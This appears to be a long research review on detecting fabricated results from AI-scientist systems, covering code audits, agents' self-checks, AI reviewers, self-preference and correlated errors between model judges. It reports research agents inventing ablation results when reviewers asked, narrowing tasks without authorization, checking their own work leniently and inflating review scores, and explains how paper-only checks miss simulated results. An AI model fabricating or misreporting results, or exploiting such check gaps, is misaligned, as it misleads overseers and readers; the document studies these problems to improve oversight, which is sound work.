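An AI-scientist system usually writes its own logs, so they aren't independent evidence. When Luo and colleagues planted leaked data, they altered the logs to reflect it, and they acknowledge that their method may not catch misuse that the logs don't record. The checker also doesn't read code, so it would pass a program that simulates a success rate and saves it to a clearly labelled results file.

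Running the program again may not reveal a fabricated result. If the script fixes its random seed, the simulated success rate will be the same every time. Shen and colleagues found that 33 of their 96 projects reproduced the reported numbers, but eight of those had code that didn't match the report. An audit that only reran the code would have passed all eight. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code. In one of the faulty projects in the study, the report attributed an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different method.

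A record kept by the computing platform would be harder to fake than a log file, because the agent couldn't edit it. If a paper reports five long training runs but the platform's record shows that the processors were idle, log files can't prove that the runs happened. The platform's record still wouldn't reveal whether the runs used the right data or method.

### Auditors that are out of date or simply wrong

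The coding agent that audited *BadScientist* for Agents4Science had the code but misread it, and denied that four released OpenAI models existed. Its report is dated 14 October 2025 but describes OpenAI's models "as of January 2025". It argued that o3 and o4-mini didn't fit OpenAI's naming scheme and advised reviewers to ask the authors whether the names were typos. It also rated the submission high risk. That rating had some basis, since the missing results and analysis scripts were real problems, but an editor would have had to know which complaints to ignore.

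Another audit report from the same conference is dated 2024, a year before the conference. A web search would prevent many of these mistakes.

According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), the organizers of a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers announced that one paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim. Their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

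It isn't always clear whether an auditor has made a mistake. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on scientific code that had passed tests written by scientists. In a sample of 20 flags on this supposedly correct code, some marked real differences between the code and its description, and others arose from contradictions in the instructions. Some of the tests were too weak to distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The study didn't establish which flags pointed to real defects, and false-alarm rates from other code audits may include similar cases.

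These errors are easier to correct than a vague suspicion about a manuscript because the auditor can cite the file and line behind its objection. An author can then reply that o3 exists or that the times are in milliseconds.

### Reviewing the code first

Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that conferences should make the files a central part of review. They say reviewers now focus too much on writing and literature reviews, which AI has made easy to polish. Checking whether the methods work as described is still laborious and needs human experts, so they want it to count for more in the decision.

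Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, goes further and proposes replacing the authors' manuscript during review with a report written by an AI system. Authors would submit their code, data and experiment scripts with a short list of claims, naming the script and measure that support each one. The AI system, run by the conference, would rebuild the software environment, audit the code, run the experiments and write the report for human reviewers. Authors could correct the files or the list of claims, but not the report.

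In Chen's invented example, a team submits a method for scheduling network traffic and makes three claims. The code supports the first claim, that the method reduces delays, but only for artificial traffic. The evidence for the second, that the method maintains throughput, is incomplete because one baseline crashed. The report marks the third, that the method works on real 5G networks, as unsupported because the submission contains no experiment on them. A reviewer that read only the paper might have accepted all three claims based on a well-written abstract.

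This would expose many fabricated results, since a claim with no script behind it would be immediately obvious. It would be less effective against a script that simulates its results, because that script would run without errors. Chen's system would look for typed-in outputs and trace how the code calculates each measure, but it is still a design, and nobody has shown how well it would do this.

The list of claims could also affect what the auditor checks. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* found that authors' answers to a checklist can influence which code an agent inspects or runs. An auditor that opens only the scripts the authors recommend might miss one that generates fake data.

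Reading the files is fairly quick. Grading the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each, while producing them took 1,943 hours. At 28 minutes per paper, a conference the size of AAAI, with its 22,977 papers in full review, would need about 10,700 hours of machine time, or four and a half days with 100 judges running at once.

Repeating the experiments is the most expensive part of such a review. Six of the benchmark's 15 problems used a machine with eight high-end Nvidia processors. A conference that repeated every experiment would pay for much of the research a second time. Chen suggests a fixed computing budget, with a smaller set of tests for expensive projects and full audits of a sample.

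Repeating a random sample of a paper's results is much more likely to catch fabrication when many of the results are fabricated. If 10 of a paper's 50 results are fabricated, a random sample of five has a 69% chance of including at least one. If only one result is fabricated, the chance is 10%. Reading the code for all 50 first and repeating the most doubtful results should work better, provided that the results the auditor doubts are more likely to be fabricated than the others.

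People would still have to settle the disputed cases, and Chen notes that many conferences already lack enough reviewers to check files. An auditor with ReAgent's error rates would give those reviewers a lot of extra work, since 16 of the 39 projects it flagged were sound.

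## Research agents checking their own work

If research agents caught their own false claims, an audit after submission would find fewer of them. Many AI-scientist systems therefore include self-checks, in which the agent examines its work before submitting it.

The simplest self-check is reflection, in which a model rereads its draft, lists the faults and rewrites it. Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo, does this three times per paper, looking at the logic, formatting and figures. Agents also write scripts to check whether all the planned runs have finished. *Into the Unknown* relaunched its agents and had each one inspect its own workspace. In other systems, an internal reviewer, usually another language model, criticizes the paper, and the writing agent revises it in response.

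### Sixty-four run records

Despite the relaunches in *Into the Unknown*, no submission met all the requirements. To find out why, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and looked for recurring behaviour. Many runs showed more than one kind:

| Behaviour | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Lenient self-verification | Treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it | 58 (91%) |
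| Insufficient backtracking | Noticed an unmet requirement, but wrote it up as a shortfall or settled for a weaker solution | 34 (53%) |
| Unauthorized narrowing of the task | Replaced the required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a smaller aim | 21 (33%) |

There were no fully successful runs to compare these with, so lenient checking might be almost as common in good research. It is also unclear which agents the sample covers. The paper describes it as drawn from 105 submissions by all nine agents, but the nine agents produced 135. Seven agents would have produced 105, and one list of the models tested names only seven, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three models that ever passed the integrity check. If the sample omitted them too, 91% may be too high for the best agents of late 2026.

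Of the three behaviours, lenient self-verification leads most directly to false claims. An agent that gives up early does poor research but can still report it honestly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one run. Its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials in a transfer test. The agent acknowledged the missed targets and framed the paper around them instead of improving the method. It then checked that its experimental records were complete, which didn't address the failure.

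Running for longer didn't seem to help either. Lee and colleagues found that, among papers by the same agent, those from longer runs did not pass a larger share of the integrity questions. But harder problems probably take longer, which could hide some benefit from extra checking.

### A script that reported 41 of 41

One run by Claude Fable 5 shows how a self-check can fail without any arithmetical mistake:

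1. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions, each with a certain parameter set to 6 and then to 7.
2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments, but the program's schedule included these families only at 7.
3. It then wrote a script to check for missing results, and copied the list of expected runs from that schedule.
4. All 41 scheduled runs finished, so the script reported 41 of 41 complete and nothing missing.

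The four planned runs at 6 never started. In later reviews the agent kept relying on the script and didn't compare its list with the original plan.

The script checked whether every scheduled run had finished, but the agent needed to check whether every planned run had finished. The script could not detect a planned run that was never scheduled, however often it was rerun. If the rest of the schedule matched the plan, a check against the plan would have reported that 41 of 45 runs had finished.

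A check based on an agent's own work misses whatever that work left out. Suppose the agent behind the image classifier plans five training runs but schedules only four. A script can confirm that every scheduled run finished and that the reported mean matches the result files, even if the paper wrongly describes that mean as an average over five seeds. Searching an agent's own files for each reported number has a similar weakness, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it accepts almost all misattributed numbers.

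*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI-scientist systems, points out that the checks built into coding agents show only that a program behaves as a test requires, while a paper needs evidence for a scientific claim. If the same agent writes the program and the test, one misunderstanding can affect both.

The obvious remedy is to compare the finished work with a list made before the work began. Fable 5 had such a list in its plan, but nothing required the comparison. The program that relaunched the agent could have run the comparison automatically.

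### When a reviewer asks for results that don't exist

Internal reviewers provide a second opinion, but their criticism also prompted the invented ablation studies mentioned earlier. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, from November 2025, explains how this happened. The system starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper about the result. The Tokyo team used three published papers, with their authors' permission. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the experimental code and the manuscripts.

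After the experiments had ended, the writing agent received summaries of the results and drafted the paper, and AI reviewers built on GPT-4o criticized its drafts. The agent couldn't run more experiments during revision, so when a reviewer asked for more ablation studies, it could only leave the criticism unanswered, admit the limitation or make up the results. It often made them up, but the team doesn't report exactly how often or how much the review scores rose.

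The reviewers could not have noticed fabricated results because they did not have the result files. One kind read only the text, and the other also examined the figures. The team concludes that a person would have to go through the files to find out whether an ablation study was real.

AI reviewers at Agents4Science praised the comprehensive ablation studies in papers from an earlier version of the system. The team doesn't say whether all of those studies were genuine.

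Telling the writing agent not to invent data wasn't enough, so the team also gave it fuller summaries that clearly listed each experiment's settings and outcome. A program converted the ablation results directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

Some fabricated content remained despite these checks. The system wrote six papers from each of the three originals, and an author who knew the original well picked the best of the six. The team then compared the three chosen papers with their code and results, and found that at least two described extra experiments that were never run. These were in the ablation and analysis sections, where readers are less likely to notice fabrication than in the main results.

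The system's check on its own experiments was also too narrow, because it kept changing the method until the score beat the original's. One project's task was to tell familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The standard test code puts familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches, and the agent often adjusted its scores using statistics from each batch. Those statistics depended on which group the batch came from, so the apparent improvement was false. The runs were real and the numbers could be traced to the logs, but an expert would have recognized the mistake immediately.

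### Keeping the papers that score best

A system can inflate its scores without any agent responding to a review, by writing several drafts and keeping the one that the reviewer rates highest.

Suppose that a review score *s* is the paper's true quality *q* plus an independent error *e*, and that both vary between drafts in a bell curve. When a system keeps the highest-scoring draft, the expected share of its score advantage that reflects real quality is

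Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*e*)).

If the drafts' quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, then on average 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of a draft's score advantage reflects better quality. Drafts that report the same experiments probably differ little in quality, so most of the advantage will come from reviewer error.

Invented results make this worse if they raise the score. Suppose one draft in five contains an invented ablation study, and such a draft always outscores drafts without one. A system that keeps the best of five drafts will then choose one with an invented study 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The real effect would be smaller, because an invented study won't always give a draft the top score.

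DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer with 14 billion parameters, gave 6 out of 10 to one of the papers the Tokyo team had selected. It gave 6.25 and 6.5 to other papers based on the same original, though these contained more false numbers and claims. Choosing by score would have meant choosing a less accurate paper. However, the team knew the scores when it reread those papers, and this is only one set of six.

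*AgentRxiv* (2025), a study of research agents that share their papers, describes a similar problem in Agent Laboratory. The system scored its draft reports by conference criteria and kept the best one. Some reports contained realistic numbers that didn't match the experiments. The developers suspected that the scoring favoured reports with higher results, but didn't test this. They removed the false reports by hand.

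Training on review scores goes further, because it changes the model that writes the papers. According to *AppliedScientist*, CycleResearcher's developers had a companion reviewer score pairs of papers, then trained the writing model to be more likely to produce papers like the higher-scoring one in each pair. The system ran no new experiments while refining its papers, so better evidence can't explain any rise in its scores during refinement.

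DeepReviewer gave six of CycleResearcher's papers, which had simulated experiments, an average score of 3.92. Ten papers from the 2024 AI Scientist averaged 3.30 and three from The AI Scientist-v2 averaged 2.75, although both systems ran real experiments. Papers with simulated experiments can therefore outscore papers with real ones. The scores don't show how much the training helped, because the samples are small and developers usually publish their better papers. To measure the training's effect on fabrication, researchers could train one model on the scores of a paper-only reviewer and another on those of an artifact-based reviewer, then audit both models' papers.

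### Higher scores from the same experiments

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) measured how much AI reviewers' scores can rise when a paper is rewritten but its experiments stay the same. GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, guided by an AI review. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the original and rewritten versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

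Clearer writing may justify some of that increase. But many of the changes only added hedging or emphasis, and most of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the results didn't support. One of the four prompts also told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so the average doesn't come only from ordinary rewriting. Still, half a point from a single automatic rewrite could get a borderline paper accepted.

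In *AppliedScientist*, a research agent revised 30 papers that ICLR had rejected or barely accepted, rewriting the text, editing the code and running new experiments. The system's own reviewer gave the originals an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53. Stanford Reviewer, which was not used to guide the revisions, gave 5.50 and 6.15.

The gain was therefore 1.16 points on the scores of the reviewer that guided the revisions and 0.65 on those of the outside reviewer. The revisions may have added features that the first reviewer in particular scores highly, or the two reviewers may use the scale differently. Both gains are also somewhat inflated because they use the best-scoring of five revisions, which would usually beat the original by chance even if the revisions changed nothing.

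The agent's scores improved much less when it received the same self-review prompt in every round instead of fresh reviews. Specific criticism therefore seems to help more than a general instruction to look for faults. But both reviewers saw only the manuscripts, so they couldn't check whether the tables in the revised papers match the new experiments.

### Checks that removed false claims

Some systems check claims against the files while the paper is still a draft. *ScientistOne* describes a Google system in which the writing model attaches a source, such as a line in a log, to every factual claim. A separate component compares each claim with its source, and another step rewrites or removes any that fail the check.

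The Google team compared this system with four others on five problems in computer systems design. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote 15 papers. The team left three papers per system out of the score check because their scores depended on the hardware.

| System | Reported scores confirmed | Methods that matched the code | Average AI review score (1–10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 4.5 |
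| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 3.4 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 1.9 |

ScientistOne's papers matched their evidence best and received the highest review scores, so accuracy and high scores don't always conflict. A reviewer that sees only the paper penalizes claims that contradict the paper's own tables, and the claim checker removes many of those claims.

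The comparison doesn't isolate the checker, however, because the systems differ in many other ways. In AutoResearchClaw, for example, the writing agent never sees the final code's logic. The AI Scientist-v2's design also didn't suit these problems, and the Google team advises against comparing its methods score with the others.

The checker missed one invented method. The paper described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. ScientistOne's check on numbers is also fairly loose, accepting any number within 5% of one on the log line that the writing model cites. If the model reported a baseline's 84.2% as the new method's result and cited the baseline's log line, the number would pass.

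*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system with three such checks. A reviewer inspects the evaluation code and results, then decides which claims the results support. Later, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw files. The reviewers open the files themselves because a summary from the agent that did the work could repeat that agent's mistakes.

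ARIS can also run experiments in response to criticism, which Jr. AI Scientist couldn't do while writing. In one eight-hour run, it launched more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence didn't support, while its internal review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. Yang and colleagues don't generalize from this single run, and they warn that the system can adapt too closely to its reviewer's preferences.

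*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports all five evaluation runs of another system. The research agent, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, had to record its plans before running the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 then recomputed the results of every first draft and checked that the plans came before the results. It found problems of interpretation, which the research agent fixed. The early plans gave the reviewer a list of intended work that didn't depend on what the agent later finished. But the research agent also supplied the program that recomputed the numbers, so a mistake in its analysis could carry over into the check. Every run had a reviewer, so the study can't show how many of these problems the agent would have fixed alone.

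An agent may also report honestly without a reviewer's prompting. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that researchers read all the code and raw model outputs from two projects and found no misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick favourable results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was a way of avoiding the task, much like the insufficient backtracking in the 64 run records. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents misreport their work.

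### Agents reviewing one another

Adding agents of the same kind doesn't reliably make the checking stricter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both targets was impossible.

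With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software written by a team of agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but small with two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having the agents review each other's work, giving each programmer a separate reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't reliably close it either.

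The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The run records show that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to fix the harm when they found it, which may explain why this remedy worked. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but they explained much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender.

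AI-scientist systems often divide their checks in a similar way. One component inspects the code, another the figures and another the text, and each may approve its part without tracing a number from the training run to the table. A single agent that is responsible for that whole path and can delete claims might catch more fabricated results. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this on research papers. Their software tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal, which is a different problem from false reporting.

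## Errors that generator and reviewer share

Srinivasan and colleagues built each team on a single Claude model, so reviewer and programmer may have had the same weaknesses. Other systems, including Fujimura's and The AI Scientist, use models from different companies for the research and the review. Whether this helps depends on why the reviewer would have missed the fault.

An AI reviewer may rate a paper too highly because the same model wrote it, a bias called self-preference. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on similar data in similar ways. Any group of reviewers will miss a fabrication if none of them has the files that would expose it. Switching to another company's model should remove most self-preference and may reduce shared mistakes, but the new reviewer would still lack those files.

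### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose that two AI reviewers each miss half of all fabrications. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. More generally, if each misses a share *m* and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 50% of fabrications and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40%, of the fabrications. Adding the second reviewer then raises the share caught from 50% to 60%, compared with 75% if the misses were independent. The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of genuine papers, independently of the other, an editor who follows up every flag will investigate 19% of genuine papers.

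Two reviewers' errors can have a correlation of 0.6 even if the models don't resemble each other. Suppose 375 of 1,000 fabrications leave no trace in the manuscript, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 625. Each reviewer then catches 500 and misses 500. Both miss the 375 that leave no trace and 4% of the rest, which is 25, so they share 400 misses, or 40% of all the fabrications. This gives a correlation of 0.6, even though the reviewers' errors were independent on the fabrications that left a trace.

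| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 37.5% leave no trace |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 37.5% |

In the right-hand column, reviewers beyond the second add almost no benefit. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot distinguish an invented result from a genuine one when the text would be the same either way, so only a reviewer with the code or logs could bring the figure below 37.5%.

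### Models that prefer their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote which, and tended to prefer its own.

For each pair of models, the rates at which the two models chose their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. If both models had judged only by quality and agreed about it, the rates would have added up to exactly 100%, because both would have chosen a given model's summaries equally often. Differences in quality therefore can't fully explain why the models preferred their own summaries, unless the models disagreed about quality.

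The models could also recognize their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 correctly identified its summaries 73.5% of the time. After Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, both were more than 90% accurate. Versions that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more. In another experiment, the team labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

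These models are now obsolete, and judging a short summary is very different from reviewing a paper. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports more favourable results for stronger models. Much of their preference for their own answers was justified because the answers were better. The unjustified preference occurred mostly on tasks that the judging model had done badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they favoured their own answer more strongly. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this unjustified preference.

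No one has shown that this pattern carries over to research papers. If it does, self-preference would be worst for fabricated results, since a model that invents an ablation study has done that part of the work badly.

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrite papers, and found that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Self-preference could explain the difference, but Claude may change its scores less in response to any rewriting. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no Claude model rewrote the papers.

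### Similar mistakes from different companies

Avoiding self-preference is fairly easy if the editor knows which model wrote the paper. Similarity between models is harder to avoid.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

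Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Certain wrong answers would tempt anyone, and if the official answer is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. The study has no human comparison to show how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

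The team also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions they had answered correctly and it had not.

An AI reviewer rarely works out for itself what a paper's results should be, so it wouldn't make this mistake with an invented table. But it could share the writing model's expectations about which results are normal. A model that invents an accuracy for the image classifier might choose 84.2% because similar papers report similar figures, and a reviewer trained on those papers wouldn't flag the number as unusual. Shared errors could plausibly arise this way, but these studies didn't test it.

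Agreement on wrong answers also isn't quite the right measure for fabrication. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a reviewer can miss a fabrication in only one way, by not flagging it. The useful question is how often two reviewers are wrong about the same papers. Error consistency, an older measure, compares the observed agreement *c*<sub>obs</sub>, the share of cases that both get right or both get wrong, with the agreement *c*<sub>exp</sub> expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

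*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

For the two reviewers that each miss half of all fabrications and jointly miss 40%, the share that both catch is also 40%. They therefore agree on 80% of fabrications, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and *κ* is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They also had nine models judge written answers by 39 others, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B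 scored 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after adjusting for the judged models' accuracy, so the judges weren't just rewarding more accurate models. This suggests that choosing a judge from another company, as King and Worthington did, removes only part of the bias.

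Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that trend has continued, the best AI reviewers of 2026 will miss fewer fabrications than earlier ones, but adding a second reviewer will help less than its accuracy suggests. Both 2025 studies mostly used models that are now out of date, and neither involved research papers.

### Agreement between AI reviewers

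Some evidence comes from peer review itself, where Baumann and colleagues found that different AI reviewers' scores for ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviews were also more alike in wording and content than human reviews of the same paper. Part of that similarity came from stock phrases such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. But the gap in similarity between AI and human reviews grew when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries can't explain it.

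These figures don't show that the reviewers miss the same faults. Two reviewers who judged every paper perfectly would have a correlation of 1 and share no errors. The low correlation with human scores makes perfect judgment unlikely, but human referees disagree a great deal with each other, which limits how closely any reviewer can match their scores.

When Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured repetition between AI reviews of *Nature*-family papers, they too were measuring overlap in what the reviewers noticed, not in what they missed. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83% of the human referees' criticisms, but made fewer than half of those criticisms themselves. Models can evidently comment on the right figure and still miss a problem that a person sees in it, but the study can't show whether different models miss the same fabricated figures.

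### What averaging can't fix

Many systems average the scores of several reviewers, hoping that their errors will cancel out. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem about how quickly this works. Suppose that *M* reviewers give scores between *a* and *b*, each with random variation of variance *σ*². If their average score over endless repetitions would be a distance *γ* from the acceptance threshold, then

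Pr(*ŷ* ≠ *y*\*) ≤ exp(−*Mγ*² / (2*σ*² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)*γ*)).

Here *ŷ* is the panel's actual decision, and *y*\* is the decision it would make if all the random variation averaged out. The theorem limits how often the two differ. But *y*\* can be wrong, because it comes from the reviewers' average score.

For example, suppose that a panel would give an invented paper an average of 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, that the threshold is 7 and that *σ* is 1. A deviation here means rejecting the invented paper. The theorem guarantees only that the chance of this is at most 69% with three reviewers, but at most about 2% with 30. Adding reviewers therefore makes the panel more certain to accept the paper.

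The theorem assumes that the reviewers' random variations are independent, which is reasonable for a given paper if each model runs separately. But a misjudgment that all the models share is part of their average, not random variation around it, and the theorem does not account for it.

To include it, one has to measure each reviewer's error from the score that the paper deserves. Suppose that these errors have variance *s*² and that any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*. Then a part with variance *r* × *s*² is common to all the reviewers, and the rest, (1 − *r*)*s*², belongs to each separately. Averaging *M* reviewers shrinks only the separate part:

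*r* × *s*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*M* = *s*²(1 + (*M* − 1)*r*)/*M*.

If *s* is 1 point and *r* is 0.6, three reviewers reduce the variance from 1 to 0.73, compared with 0.33 if their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers can't bring it below *r* × *s*², which is 0.6 here.

Jiang and colleagues checked their theorem by simulating 5,000 papers, and the panels' decisions deviated much less often than the bound allows. But the simulated reviewers' errors were independent by design, so the simulation couldn't test the effect of shared errors.

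If AI reviewers overrate every paper by the same amount, a higher acceptance threshold corrects the error. The team used real ICLR submissions to set its thresholds for this reason. A higher threshold can't correct scores that are inflated only for well-presented fabrications, because an editor would have to know which papers those are.

### A second model on the same errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) directly measured how many errors two reviewers both miss. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of software material in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks, and, according to the run logs, planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini 2.5 models and new sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the material without seeing the conversation in which it was written.

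| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---:|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 of these in common, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.31. Some of that correlation must come from errors that were hard for any reviewer to find, but it is well below the 0.6 in the earlier example.

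Replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review clearly found more errors. But the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped more because it was a better reviewer than because it was a different model. The lighter of the two Gemini models did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which supports this reading.

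Changing the model made some difference to which errors the reviewers found. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors they found between them, two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59%, and one session of each shared 46%. All the reviewers from other companies did better than Claude on the tutorials, but Claude did better on the code, perhaps because it could recognize patterns in how it writes programs.

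A reviewer from another company also has its own knowledge gaps. Song classified 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models as products of the reviewer's training, and 136 of these claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. The Agents4Science auditor that denied o3 existed made the same kind of mistake. The classification used keywords and nobody checked it by hand, but it suggests that differences between models can add false alarms as well as detections.

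The data have serious problems. The three sets of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the size of the mixed pair's lead depends on the set used. No raw output survives for Claude's reviews, and Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have made Claude look worse than it was. The study also used only one writing model, and its planted errors were ordinary mistakes in software material, not invented results.

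### Thirty papers under a second judge

*Into the Unknown* provides the nearest direct test on machine-written papers. In it, an OpenAI judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave the most passes to OpenAI's agents, so it may have favoured its own company.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, three or four by each agent, with the same instructions, questions and scoring program. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

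The doubling is less dramatic than it looks because the sample contained 24 failures and only six passes, so there were four times as many chances to turn a failure into a pass as the reverse. The answers to individual questions are better evidence that Claude was more lenient. The share of integrity questions on which it failed a submission was 5.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 70 times.

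| Maker of the agent | Submissions | Questions failed, GPT-6 Astra judging | Questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 judging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents well ahead. Any bias Claude may have toward its own company's agents was too small to change that order. The number checker, which uses no language model, also ranked OpenAI's agents first. Of the numbers that human annotators had traced to the right source, it certified 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents, so OpenAI's agents didn't rank first simply because their files were easier to check. OpenAI's lead on integrity is therefore probably real, at least in this benchmark.

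The size of the lead is less certain. As a judge, Claude assigned Anthropic's agents a failure rate 8.6 points lower than GPT-6 Astra did, but for OpenAI's agents its rate was only 2.2 points lower. Claude may have favored Anthropic's agents, or GPT-6 Astra may have been unusually strict with them, because the comparison shows only the difference between the judges.

The difference could also have arisen without favoritism. GPT-6 Astra had failed OpenAI's agents on only 3.5% of the questions, so Claude couldn't have lowered their rate by 8.6 points. In relative terms, Claude removed the largest share of failures for OpenAI's agents, about 63%, compared with 51% for Anthropic's and about one-seventh for the open-weight models.

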